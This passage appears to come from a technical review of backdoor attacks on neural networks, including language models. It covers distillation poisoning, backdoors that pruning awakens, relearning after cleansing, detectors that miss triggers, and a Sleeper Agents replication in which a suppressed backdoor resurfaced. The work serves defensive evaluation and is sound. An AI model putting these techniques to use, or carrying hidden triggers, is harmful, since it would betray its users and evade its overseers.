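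Repairing the teacher before distillation worked better against BackWeak than it had against SCAR. After three BackWeak teachers were repaired with Neural Attention Distillation, their students had ASRs between 3% and 10%, about the same as never-poisoned students of the same types. The students lost 3 to 5 points of clean accuracy, while the teachers lost between 9 and 24.

### Poisoned data and a clean teacher

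A student can also acquire a backdoor when the teacher is clean, if an attacker can add images to the distillation data. Ordinary poisoning works poorly for this. If the attacker adds patched stop signs labelled "priority sign", the clean teacher still outputs "stop", so the distillation term pulls the student away from the false label.

Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) get round this with adversarial examples in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*. The attacker first alters each stop sign slightly, so that it still looks like a stop sign but the clean teacher classifies it as a priority sign, and then adds the patch. The teacher's output now matches the incorrect label. The alterations differ from image to image while the patch is always the same, so the student learns to rely on the patch. After training, the patch alone makes the student misclassify an otherwise unaltered stop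 sign.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the source class was deer and the target was frog. A student distilled on clean data labelled 3% to 4% of patched deer as frogs. With the best methods of altering the images, this rose to between 97% and 100%. Other methods were much less effective, and one reached only 6% to 13%. Ma and colleagues suggest that in such cases the student learned to recognise the alteration instead of the patch, and the test images contained only the patch.

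They also varied how much the student relied on the teacher. Under ordinary poisoning, ASR fell from nearly 100% when the student learned from labels alone to nearly zero when it learned from the teacher's outputs alone. Under the new attack, ASR stayed above roughly 80% at every setting. Since the student ignores labels when it learns only from the teacher, an attacker wouldn't need to control the labels. The attack is therefore relevant to users who collect unlabelled images from the web and let the teacher classify them.

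According to the abstract, the attack works at a poisoning rate of 10%, where the ASR was about 75%. This poisoning rate is a share of the deer images, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the attacker had replaced only 1% of the whole dataset.

For ten ImageNet classes, the researchers used an image generator to produce pictures of chihuahuas that the teacher took for Egyptian cats. ASR was between 90% and 98% for three combinations of teacher and student. Students distilled on clean data had rates between 7% and 39%, so in some cases much of the ASR was ordinary misclassification. The main experiments cover only one pair of classes per dataset, and other pairs may be harder to link.

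### What a test of the teacher can establish

A user who tests only the teacher may miss a backdoor in it. SCALE-UP, a detector that checks whether predictions stay stable as an image's pixel values increase, did not distinguish triggered images from clean ones when used on BackWeak teachers, even though the trigger worked on those teachers nearly every time.

Even a perfect test would not solve the second problem. A SCAR teacher classifies triggered images correctly, so there is no misbehaviour to find. Neural Cleanse found nothing suspicious in two SCAR teachers and flagged two classes in a third, but neither was the target class. In Ma and colleagues' attack, the teacher really is clean, so a clean result is correct but does not show whether the student is clean.

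A user who finds a backdoor in a teacher has good reason to reject it, but can't infer that students already distilled from it are dangerous. The RLHF-p teacher answered 93% of triggered harmful requests, while its student answered 2%. BackWeak teachers with the same ASR had students whose ASRs were at opposite extremes.

Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the distilled student whatever the result for the teacher. A useful control for a candidate trigger is a network of the same design trained on the same data without the suspect teacher. If the trigger works equally well on the student and the control, the teacher is probably not the cause. Both networks learned from the same images, so the control can't rule out poisoned data, and the user still has to check where the images came from.

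## What can remain when the attack success rate is low

An attack success rate near zero after cleansing shows that the original trigger no longer works on the test images, but the link between trigger and target may remain. The network may still respond to the trigger internally, too weakly to determine the output, and a later change to the weights or the input could bring the old behaviour back.

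Some attackers rely on this difference. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (CVPR 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested a backdoor that stays dormant until someone compresses the model. Its ASR was 0.40% in the original model and 99.99% after 50% pruning. A buyer who tested only the original model would have found nothing wrong, even with the right trigger.

### How quickly the backdoor comes back

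Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, re-trained cleansed image classifiers for five epochs and measured ASR before and after. For CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these, depending on the attack, had the trigger and the attacker's label, and the rest were clean. That should be too few poisoned images to teach a backdoor to a network that never had one. If a cleansed network learns the backdoor this quickly, it has probably kept some of the original one.

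Models cleaned with two of the leading defences, the pruning method ANP and feature shift tuning, regained an average ASR of about 82% and 85% respectively. The next table covers one setting, a CIFAR-10 network with 5% of its original training data poisoned, and gives averages and ranges over four attacks, in per cent. BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, and I-BAU trains the model against perturbations that imitate a trigger.

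| Model | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning | Range after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2–8.1 |
| Cleansed with the true trigger | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.4–4.9 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 | 54.9–100 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 | 72.2–100 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 | 68.6–100 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7 | 93.9 | 85.5–100 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 | 94.0–100 |

Before relearning, models treated with feature shift tuning had an attack success rate (ASR) as low as that of models that never had a backdoor, but after relearning their average ASR was the second highest. Measuring only the residual ASR would have missed this.

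The first two rows are essential because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. Min and colleagues warn that ten images with the BadNets patch would significantly raise the ASR of a never-poisoned CIFAR-10 model, so they used five, and only one for the blended-noise attack. An ASR of 90% after relearning is therefore informative only if a never-poisoned model re-trained on the same images stays low, for example at 3%.

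The second control tests whether a network that once had a backdoor always relearns it quickly. Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on images with the real trigger and their correct labels, which a real defender could do only by knowing the trigger. These models resisted relearning as well as never-poisoned ones, so fast relearning isn't inevitable. However, the fine-tuning trained the models to ignore this exact trigger, and it may have masked the old link between the trigger and the attacker's label instead of erasing it.

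What the other models kept is also uncertain. A backdoor needs a part of the network that detects the trigger and a connection from that detector to the target. If cleansing cuts only the connection, a few poisoned images can restore it, because the detector is still there. Training the cleansed model to associate the old trigger with a new target would help show which part survived. If the model learned the new target as quickly as it relearned the old one, then mainly the detector survived.

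Relearning was not always fast. On a deeper network cleansed with I-BAU, the BadNets patch had an ASR of only 17.9% after relearning. With 1% of the original data poisoned, the blended-noise backdoor had an ASR of 0.8% after ANP and relearning, below the never-poisoned model's 2.8%. Some combinations of attack and defence may therefore leave little of the backdoor in the model.

An outside attacker usually can't re-train someone else's model, but the owner might do it for them by fine-tuning a cleansed model on web data that contains a few poisoned images.

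### Measuring the backdoor inside the network

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) measures how much of the backdoor remains after cleansing, without re-training the model. Its backdoor existence coefficient compares the undefended model $A$, the cleansed model $D$ and a never-poisoned model $C$.

The first step is to find the neurons in each layer of $A$ whose activity is most closely tied to the trigger. The researchers then record the activity of the same neurons in all three networks on triggered images. They compare these records with centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that is high when two networks agree about which images resemble each other. Write $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ for the similarity between the cleansed and undefended models at layer $l$, and $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$ for the similarity between the never-poisoned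 and undefended ones. The last step puts the result on a common scale and averages it over the $N$ layers:

$$\mathrm{BEC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}$$

A never-poisoned model scores 0 and the undefended model scores 1. $S_{A,A}^{(l)}$ equals 1 because it compares a network with itself, so if the cleansed model's similarity at some layer is 0.9 and the never-poisoned model's is 0.6, that layer contributes $(0.9-0.6)/(1-0.6)=0.75$.

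On CIFAR-10, feature shift tuning and SAU, a defence based on adversarial training, had nearly the same average ASR over seven attacks, at 2.40% and 2.09%. Yet Zhu, Liang and Wu describe the coefficient for feature shift tuning as notably high and the one for SAU as relatively low. They also describe the coefficients for FT-SAM and I-BAU as relatively low, though these defences had higher ASRs of 4.35% and 6.80%. They suggest that feature shift tuning mainly disrupts the backdoor by giving the final layer new weights, which would leave much of the response to the trigger in earlier layers. Its fast relearning in Min and colleagues' tests fits that explanation. I-BAU fits the link between a high coefficient and relearning less well, because it had the highest ASR of all after relearning despite its relatively low coefficient.

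A high coefficient could partly reflect shared starting weights rather than a surviving backdoor. A cleansed model starts from the undefended model's weights, so its neurons are likely to behave like that model's neurons in many ways. A never-poisoned model comes from a separate training run, so neurons in the same positions may have different functions. Computing the coefficient for a model cleansed with the true trigger would show how much of it comes from the shared weights, since that model has the same starting point but resists relearning the backdoor.

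A layer's score is also unstable when a never-poisoned network already resembles the undefended one at that layer. If $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$ is 0.98, raising the cleansed model's similarity from 0.98 to 0.99 moves the score from 0 to 0.5. This is most likely in early layers, which tend to detect simple patterns such as edges.

### Could any model be fooled in the same way?

A dormant backdoor matters more if an attacker can use it without changing the weights, and altering the original trigger may be enough to revive it. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that, across the defences they tested, the more of the backdoor their coefficient detected, the more often altered triggers tended to succeed. But an altered trigger may also work on networks that were never poisoned, as ADBA's trigger did, and in that case its success is not due to an old backdoor.

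The comparison with never-poisoned models gives this objection considerable support. When the attacker knew the model's weights, altered triggers had these average success rates, in per cent:

| Network and dataset | Never-poisoned models | Cleansed models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33 | 67.14 |
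| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, most of the 93.92% could come from a weakness that every such network has. That average also includes models on which the original trigger still worked. Neural Cleanse, for example, left four of the seven backdoors at an ASR of 97% or more. The average for the four defences with an average residual ASR below 7% is 92.2%, about 7 points higher than for the never-poisoned models. The gap on Tiny ImageNet is 31 points, which is much harder to explain by ordinary weakness.

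The controls therefore show that cleansed models are easier to fool than never-poisoned ones, by an amount that varies widely, but an altered trigger's success may not come entirely from the old backdoor. The relearning test gives clearer evidence because the ASR of its controls stays near zero, so nearly all of the regained ASR depends on the model's history.

### The path back to the backdoored weights

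Min and colleagues explain fast relearning by where cleansing leaves the model's weights. They take the backdoored weights $W_0$ and the cleansed weights $W_1$ and test the models on the straight line between them:

$$W(u)=(1-u)\,W_0+u\,W_1,\qquad 0\le u\le 1$$

Unlike the curves in TSC, this line is used only for measurement. Clean accuracy hardly changes along the line, but ASR does. For most defences, ASR rises above 20% once the backdoored weights make up more than half of the mixture. For a model cleansed with the true trigger, ASR stays at 2% or less until the backdoored weights make up more than 80%.

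On this account, ordinary cleansing stops soon after the trigger stops working, so a little re-training is enough to make it work again. If ASR starts to rise at $u^*$, the model has to move back a distance of $(1-u^*)\,\|W_1-W_0\|$, which is half the line when $u^*=0.5$ and 80% of it when $u^*=0.2$. The length of each line also matters, since half of a long line can be further than 80% of a short one. Re-training needn't follow a straight line, so the measurement is only suggestive.

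A defence built on the idea provides a better test. In Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the defender starts from the backdoored weights and trains on clean images together with images that have a reconstructed trigger and their correct labels. If $W$ is the current set of weights, the defender minimises the loss at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model:

$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2};\,x,y\right)\right]$$

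At each step, the defender moves a distance $\rho$ back towards $W_0$, computes the gradient there and applies it to $W$. The backdoor is stronger at the displaced point, so the gradient keeps pushing the model away from $W_0$ even after the trigger has stopped working at $W$. FT-SAM's displacement depends only on the loss on clean images.

In the CIFAR-10 setting from the first table, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2%, which rose only to 4.6% after relearning. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. To test whether any displaced gradient would work, Min and colleagues combined FT-SAM with the same reconstructed triggers. After relearning, its ASR was at least 92% for all four attacks. The direction of the displacement therefore matters, which supports the path-based explanation.

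The results elsewhere are good but less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports an average ASR below 4.5% after relearning on all three datasets and an accuracy loss of around 2 points. In the tables, however, the average ASR on Tiny ImageNet is 7.48%, with 14.26% for one attack, and accuracy fell by almost 5 points. A never-poisoned model had an ASR of at most 2.72% on that dataset.

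PAM's effectiveness also depends on $\rho$. Against blended noise, ASR after relearning was 33.29% at $\rho=0.1$, 10.06% at 0.3 and 2.69% at 0.5, while clean accuracy before relearning fell from 94.03% to 93.34%. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't match $\rho$ to it, but can follow the paper's advice to set $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%.

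### Repeating the test on more attacks

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran relearning tests with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and introduced a defence, BI-BAU, which treats cleansing as deliberate forgetting. It alters images so that their features move in the direction of the backdoor but their original content remains, then trains the model to label them correctly. This training is meant to oppose the backdoor while interfering as little as possible with the clean task. The table gives averages in per cent and uses the version of BI-BAU that doesn't need to know the target. Clean accuracy was 90.32% before any defence.

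| Cleansing method | Clean accuracy | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |
| BI-BAU | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91 | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |

PAM did far worse here than in the original tests. The 2026 paper attributes this to the reconstructed triggers, which BTI-DBF supplies. When an attack mixes backdoor features closely with clean ones, the reconstruction may miss part of the real trigger, and PAM then trains the model away from an inaccurate version of it. This fits the results for a reflection trigger (82.50% after relearning) and two clean-label attacks (69.62% and 72.66%).

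It doesn't explain the result for the simple BadNets patch. Min and colleagues found an ASR of 3.90% after PAM and relearning, and 100% after ANP and relearning. In the 2026 tests the order reversed, with 58.10% for PAM and 3.60% for ANP. Both teams used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Differences in the defence settings or the relearning could be responsible, but given a reversal this large, one relearning result is a poor basis for ranking two defences.

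The averages also make BI-BAU look closer to cleansing with the true trigger than it was. BI-BAU had the higher ASR after relearning for eight of the ten attacks. The averages are similar mainly because the true-trigger method did badly on the reflection attack, where ASR rose from 2.60% to 70.80%. Even training on the real trigger with correct labels may leave a model that relearns quickly, or this trigger may be easy for any network to learn. A never-poisoned model in the same table would help tell which. On a vision transformer, a different type of image network, BI-BAU's average ASR rose from 5.40% to 19.30%, and the BadNets patch regained 54.98%.

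### Moving the target out of reach

Yang, Xu and colleagues propose Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), which acts on the scores a model gives to each class. To identify the likely target class, the defender first trains a copy of the model to misclassify a small batch of clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. The copy loses ordinary knowledge faster than it loses the backdoor, and the defender takes the class with the highest average log-probability as the likely target. Yang, Xu and colleagues report that this found the right class every time.

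The defender next trains the model to keep that class well behind on every clean image that belongs to another class. With $z_t$ for the target's logit and $m$ for the required margin, the main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=\max\Big(0,\; z_t-\max_{j\neq t}z_j+m\Big)$$

The loss is zero once some other class scores at least $m$ higher than the target, where $m$ is 3 by default. A second term protects images near other class boundaries. The defender temporarily leaves images of the suspected class out of the ordinary classification loss. The last stage prunes the final-layer inputs whose weights for the target changed most during this training. Brief fine-tuning then restores accuracy on the target class.

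With a clean set equal to 1% of the test data, LMR reduced average ASR over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.80% to 0.53%, and clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. It also worked on backdoors that compression activates, leaving an average ASR of 0.72% over three attacks.

A larger margin between the correct class and the attacker's target class can make a trigger fail without weakening its effect on the model. Suppose the model scores "stop" 5 points above "priority sign" on a clean stop sign, and the patch shifts the difference by 12 points towards "priority sign". "Priority sign" then wins by 7 and the attack succeeds. If training widens the original lead to 15, "stop" stays ahead by 3 and the ASR is zero, although the patch still shifts the difference by 12. A stronger trigger, or later training that narrows the lead, could make the attack work again.

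In one of the paper's experiments, which used only the margin loss and the reduced classification loss, the ASR of the BadNets patch fell as the margin increased, from 69.57% at a margin of 1 to 42.77% at 2, 35.97% at 5 and 4.84% at 10. This pattern would be expected if the trigger still pushed inputs toward the target class with much of its original strength, but that class was now further away.

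Other results suggest that the full method does more. By the end of cleansing, one model misclassified 387 triggered test images and 386 clean ones, and plots of the two groups' scores looked much alike. If the trigger still produced a large shift, the scores for triggered images should lie visibly closer to the target. The features of triggered images had also moved back towards their original classes. Measuring the shift for each image before and after cleansing would show how much of LMR's success comes from a weaker response to the trigger.

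The pruning is meant to stop the backdoor returning during the clean fine-tuning that follows, and in these experiments it didn't return. But the defender keeps the pruned inputs frozen at zero during fine-tuning. Replacing the final layer later would remove that protection, and any response to the trigger in earlier layers could then reach the output again. The paper's main experiments measure ASR and accuracy, but they don't test relearning from poisoned images or measure the existence coefficient. Feature shift tuning also had a very low ASR before Min and colleagues re-trained the models it had cleansed, so LMR needs the same test before anyone can say that it removes the link.

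### Models that produce text

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It looks for the backdoor in the weight changes from fine-tuning, comparing the main directions of a backdoored model's changes with those from clean fine-tuning. Most directions were within 30 degrees of each other, but in each of six attacks on one model, one direction differed by more than 70 degrees. Removing these directions reduced ASR to zero.

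This provides another measure of what a defence leaves behind. If $\Delta W$ and $\Delta W'$ are the weight changes before and after cleansing, and the columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions, the share that remains is

$$r=\frac{\sum_l\|\Delta W'^{(l)}D^{(l)}\|_F^2}{\sum_l\|\Delta W^{(l)}D^{(l)}\|_F^2}$$

Every existing defence tested left at least 93% of the original amount, including fine-pruning, which had cut the ASR of a BadNets patch to 0.59% on image captioning. The paper's own method, OrthoPurify, finds the directions using a reference model, which the defender makes by briefly fine-tuning the public starting weights on 64 clean examples, and then subtracts them from the suspect model. This left at most 17% of the original amount, and ASR was zero in all 24 main tests.

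A high $r$ doesn't prove that a working backdoor survives. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues kept only the suspicious directions and discarded the rest of the fine-tuning, ASR was low, so the backdoor also needs some of the ordinary fine-tuning changes. Fine-pruning might have disabled the backdoor by altering those changes. OrthoPurify also needs trustworthy starting weights, which limits it to backdoors that an attacker adds while fine-tuning a clean public model.

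*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) studies why defences that stop some attacks on language models fail against others. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and finds systematic differences between the features behind backdoors from wrongly labelled data and those behind clean-label backdoors. A defence that suppresses one set of features could therefore leave the other in place.

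The replication of *Sleeper Agents* provides more direct evidence, although that part of it was not designed as a relearning test. The backdoor that pirate training had suppressed came back during later training that contained no poisoned examples, so the model must have kept it throughout.

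## Why tests without a defence, or without an informed attacker, mislead

The residual ASR depends on both the attack and the defence, so testing either on its own can mislead. Researchers sometimes judge an attack by its ASR on an undefended model and assume that a strong attack will stay strong after cleansing. They also judge defences against attacks designed only for undefended models. Undefended results can overstate or understate a threat, whereas leaving out the informed attacker nearly always makes the defence look better than it is.

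### What undefended results predict

Han and colleagues tested distillation against three newer attacks on self-supervised encoders. CTRL needs only a little poisoned data. DRUPE keeps the features of poisoned images statistically close to those of clean ones, and BLTO optimises the trigger and the encoder's features together. The table gives ASR in per cent and the share of it that survived distillation.

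| Attack | Before distillation | After distillation | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 44.05 | 9.68 | 22 |
| BLTO | 52.45 | 40.95 | 78 |
| DRUPE | 76.68 | 11.37 | 15 |

DRUPE had the highest attack success rate (ASR) before distillation, but afterwards BLTO's ASR was more than three times DRUPE's. The residual ASR is the undefended ASR multiplied by the share that survives distillation, and a test without a defence measures only the undefended ASR. The surviving share mattered more in these results, because it varied by a factor of five while the undefended ASR varied by less than a factor of two.

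If the classifier had ten equal classes, Han and colleagues' formula would give an attack success rate of about 10% with no backdoor. CTRL and DRUPE ended close to that figure, so their backdoors may have disappeared completely, but BLTO was still 31 points above it.

Han and colleagues suggest that distillation struggles to separate BLTO's backdoor features from the meaningful features of clean images because joint optimisation mixes the two. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the overlap, and they report only one ASR per attack. They also call all three attacks much stronger than earlier ones, although each had a lower undefended ASR than BadEncoder's 99%, and CTRL and DRUPE also had lower residual ASRs than BadEncoder.

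An attack's published ASR may not hold for the defender's model. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that attacks which edit a language model's weights had worked on earlier models but lost much of their effect on recent open ones. Other researchers had reported that a backdoor passed almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but it failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

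Abad and colleagues similarly found that some image attacks failed on a large dataset even without a defence. AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, had an undefended ASR of at least 95% on CIFAR-100 but no more than 0.07% on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, reached 47% to 84% on CIFAR-100 but less than 2% on ImageNet-1K. It can poison only the target class, which is about 0.1% of the ImageNet-1K data. Abad and colleagues note that many papers leave out the undefended ASR, so readers of those papers couldn't spot such a failure.

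### Measuring the cost from an undefended model

Papers usually measure how much a defence harms a model by the drop in clean accuracy from the undefended backdoored model. This works only if the undefended model was properly trained. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that the default settings for three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, leave the model undertrained. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the learning rate first drops at epoch 100, which is when training ends. A defence that fine-tunes these models therefore appears to improve their accuracy.

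To isolate this effect, Xu and colleagues ran each defence on a twin of the backdoored model, trained in the same way but with almost no poison. The benchmark's code doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins had ten poisoned images among 50,000, and they used only twins with an ASR below 5%. They also swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table gives the change in the twins' clean accuracy, in percentage points, after fine-tuning, fine-pruning or Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), with each figure averaged over 11 runs.

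| Learning rate during training | WaNet twin | BadNets twin |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | +1.84 | +2.08 |
| Falls gradually | −0.78 | −0.50 |

The published results for TSBD, a backdoor defence, show a higher average accuracy with the defence than without it (91.70% against 91.34%). This apparent gain depends on the training schedule and has nothing to do with removing a backdoor. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD's code on properly trained WaNet twins, accuracy fell by 2.59 points.

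The learning-rate schedule also affected how well defences removed the backdoor. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less in all 33 runs on properly trained models, but in only 15 of 33 runs on models whose learning rate had never fallen. The way researchers train the undefended model can therefore affect whether a defence looks effective.

The twin can reveal a higher cost as well as a false gain. SAU reduced the accuracy of BadNets models by 1.39 points and that of their twins by 2.70. If a downloaded model has a backdoor with probability $p$, the expected cost of defending it is

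$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}$$

With $p=0.01$, SAU causes an average drop of 2.69 points, nearly twice the kind of figure that papers publish. Using the twin as a control barely changes how defences rank against the same attack, because they all start from the same model. The control matters when comparing drops across attacks or assessing a claim that a defence causes no drop. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a few older image networks.

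Average accuracy can also hide damage to one class. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a defence called D3 to a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-Aware backdoor. ASR fell to 0.05% and average clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

With 100 equal classes, losing 25 points in one class lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, and small gains elsewhere easily cover it. Song and colleagues therefore calculate a loss for every class $c$, where $A_c$ is the model's accuracy on that class:

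$$D_c=\max\big(0,\;A_c^{\text{before}}-A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

They report the largest of these losses and summarise the other large ones. Some class will always lose a little accuracy by chance, since CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, but a 25-point loss is probably too large to be chance alone. The damaged classes weren't always the attacker's target, and they changed from one defence to another. A classifier's owner would want to know which class was damaged, for example if a traffic-sign classifier had become worse at recognising stop signs.

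### How researchers test defences

Abad and colleagues recorded how 183 papers tested their defences. Over 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 20% used ImageNet-1K. In their conclusion, they write that 73% used only the two small datasets, which can't be right because most papers used three datasets. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and few papers tried clean-label attacks.

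About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. The share was roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. The introduction to the same study says that researchers "almost never" run such tests, but the count is better evidence of how often they do, though it doesn't show how hard the attackers tried.

Abad's team then ran about 3,000 experiments of their own, with 16 defences, five attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus), four network designs and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. None of these attacks was designed to defeat the particular defences tested, so the experiments show how well the defences carry over to other data and networks. An informed attacker might do better.

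NAD's results were much worse on harder datasets. The table gives ranges in per cent. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K ranges are across poisoning rates. The MNIST range is approximate, is across attacks, and also covers PDB, another defence.

| Dataset | ASR after NAD | Clean accuracy after NAD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10–18 | 92–99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.5–33.2 | 61.8–65.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 42.9–50.0 | 0.1 |

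The ASR on ImageNet-1K doesn't measure a backdoor. A model that gives every image the same label has an accuracy of 0.1% on 1,000 equal classes. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the target and zero otherwise, so an average of 50% probably means that half the models had collapsed onto the target class. The lowest figure, 42.9%, is three-sevenths, which would fit three models in seven collapsing this way. NAD also left an ASR of 50.0% when there was no poisoned data. With 1,000 classes, a shared numerical failure seems more likely than chance to explain so many models collapsing onto the target class.

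The CIFAR-100 averages can also mislead, because those at the higher poisoning rates leave out Narcissus, which can poison only its target class, or 1% of the dataset. Average ASR after NAD was 32% to 33% at the two lowest poisoning rates and 20% to 25% at the two highest, but the missing attack, rather than the extra poison, could explain nearly all of the difference. If Narcissus kept its undefended average of about 69% and the other four attacks averaged 20.5%, the figure at a 5% poisoning rate, the average of all five would be 30%.

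NAD lowered accuracy even on models that had never been poisoned. The four never-poisoned CIFAR-100 networks averaged about 80% accuracy before any defence, and never-poisoned models averaged 68.3% after NAD.

Other defences' results also depended heavily on whether the attack was clean-label and on the network architecture. On CIFAR-100, AIBD and Metasift achieved a low ASR against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace had an ASR of about 22% with 53% accuracy. Averaged over attacks, Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and about 51% on a vision transformer.

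A defence that works on a harder dataset can still fail on an easier one. Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the data before training, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, with an ASR of 1% or less and 66% to 80% accuracy across the four networks. On the easier CIFAR-100, its accuracy was only 9% to 13%.

Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half of them, so a single run of such a defence is weak evidence of its effect on ASR.

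### How settings affect the comparison

NAD might still work on ImageNet-1K with different settings, despite its collapse there. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its published default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimated several of them. Wu and colleagues found that too much weight on NAD's distillation term severely reduced clean accuracy, while too little failed to suppress the Blended attack. The original NAD experiments used a different weight for each attack, so default settings were likely to do worse.

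Xu and colleagues saw a similar gap on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD cleared BadNets every time on properly trained models, but against four other attacks they got the ASR down to 5% in only one of 69 runs. A test on BadNets alone would have made all three defences look excellent. The original NAD paper had reported a residual ASR of 3% to 4% for attacks like two of those four, which add a faint second image or a reflection to the picture. The networks and some of the data differed, so the settings may not account for the whole gap.

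Choosing settings separately for each attack makes a defence look better than it is if the choice uses information that a defender wouldn't have. BackdoorBench chooses the pruning threshold for ANP using ASR on the test images. With a rule that didn't use ASR, the twins' loss of accuracy under ANP rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points for BadNets and from 1.78 to 6.79 for WaNet. The benchmark had therefore made ANP look much less harmful to accuracy than it would be for a real user.

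A defence's settings may also have been tuned against a different attack. For its ImageNet-1K experiments, *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) adapted defence settings that Lukas and Kerschbaum had optimised against a BadNets patch in an earlier paper. It tried to improve the settings for fine-tuning and fine-pruning but found no significant gain. It did reduce the amount of pruning, to keep the loss of clean accuracy within 2%. When it fine-tuned a backdoored model, ASR fell roughly in proportion to the accuracy loss it allowed. A residual ASR therefore means little unless the paper also states how much accuracy loss it allowed.

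### What a fair adaptive test requires

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the attacks that a particular attacker could carry out, $\theta_a$ the model that attack $a$ produces and $D$ the defence. What a defender wants to know is

$$R^*=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathrm{ASR}\big(D(\theta_a)\big)$$

Researchers can test only some of these attacks, so the highest ASR they find is, apart from random error, only a lower limit on the worst case, $R^*$. Results from BadNets and Blended may be far below $R^*$, because these attacks weren't designed to get past any defence.

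A good adaptive attack starts from the defence's assumptions. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) gives the example of a defence that assumes a single neuron encodes the backdoor. An attacker who knows this can try to spread the backdoor over several neurons. An attacker who expects NAD can train the model to produce normal attention maps, and the SCAR attack prepares for distillation by simulating it.

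The decoy defence of Zhu and colleagues relies on the network learning poisoned images faster than clean ones, so their adaptive attacker alters the poisoned images to slow that learning. On CIFAR-10 without the defence, the altered attack still implanted a backdoor, with an ASR of 99.99%. This check is essential because an attack that fails without the defence can't be used to test the defence. The model's clean accuracy was 88.23%, about 6 points below the average for ordinary attacks in the same paper. Adapting an attack to evade a defence may therefore reduce clean accuracy, and a buyer might notice a loss that large.

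Researchers also have to state what the attacker in a test can do. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, attackers have all the clean data and know the network's design, but can't interfere with training once they have released the poisoned dataset. Those limits suit a defence used during training. They would be too strict for a defence used by someone who downloads a finished model, because the attacker may have controlled the whole training run.

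Both sides need a fair chance to adjust their settings. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* recommends optimising the attack against the defence and the defence against the attack, as in a game. If $d$ stands for the defence's settings, a cautious defender looks for

$$\min_{d}\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathrm{ASR}\big(D_d(\theta_a)\big)$$

while keeping clean accuracy above an agreed level. Researchers can do this during development, when they plant the backdoors themselves. Afterwards they should fix $d$, or fix a rule for choosing it from clean data, and let the attacker respond. Adjusting the defence again after seeing the final attack would give it knowledge that no user has.

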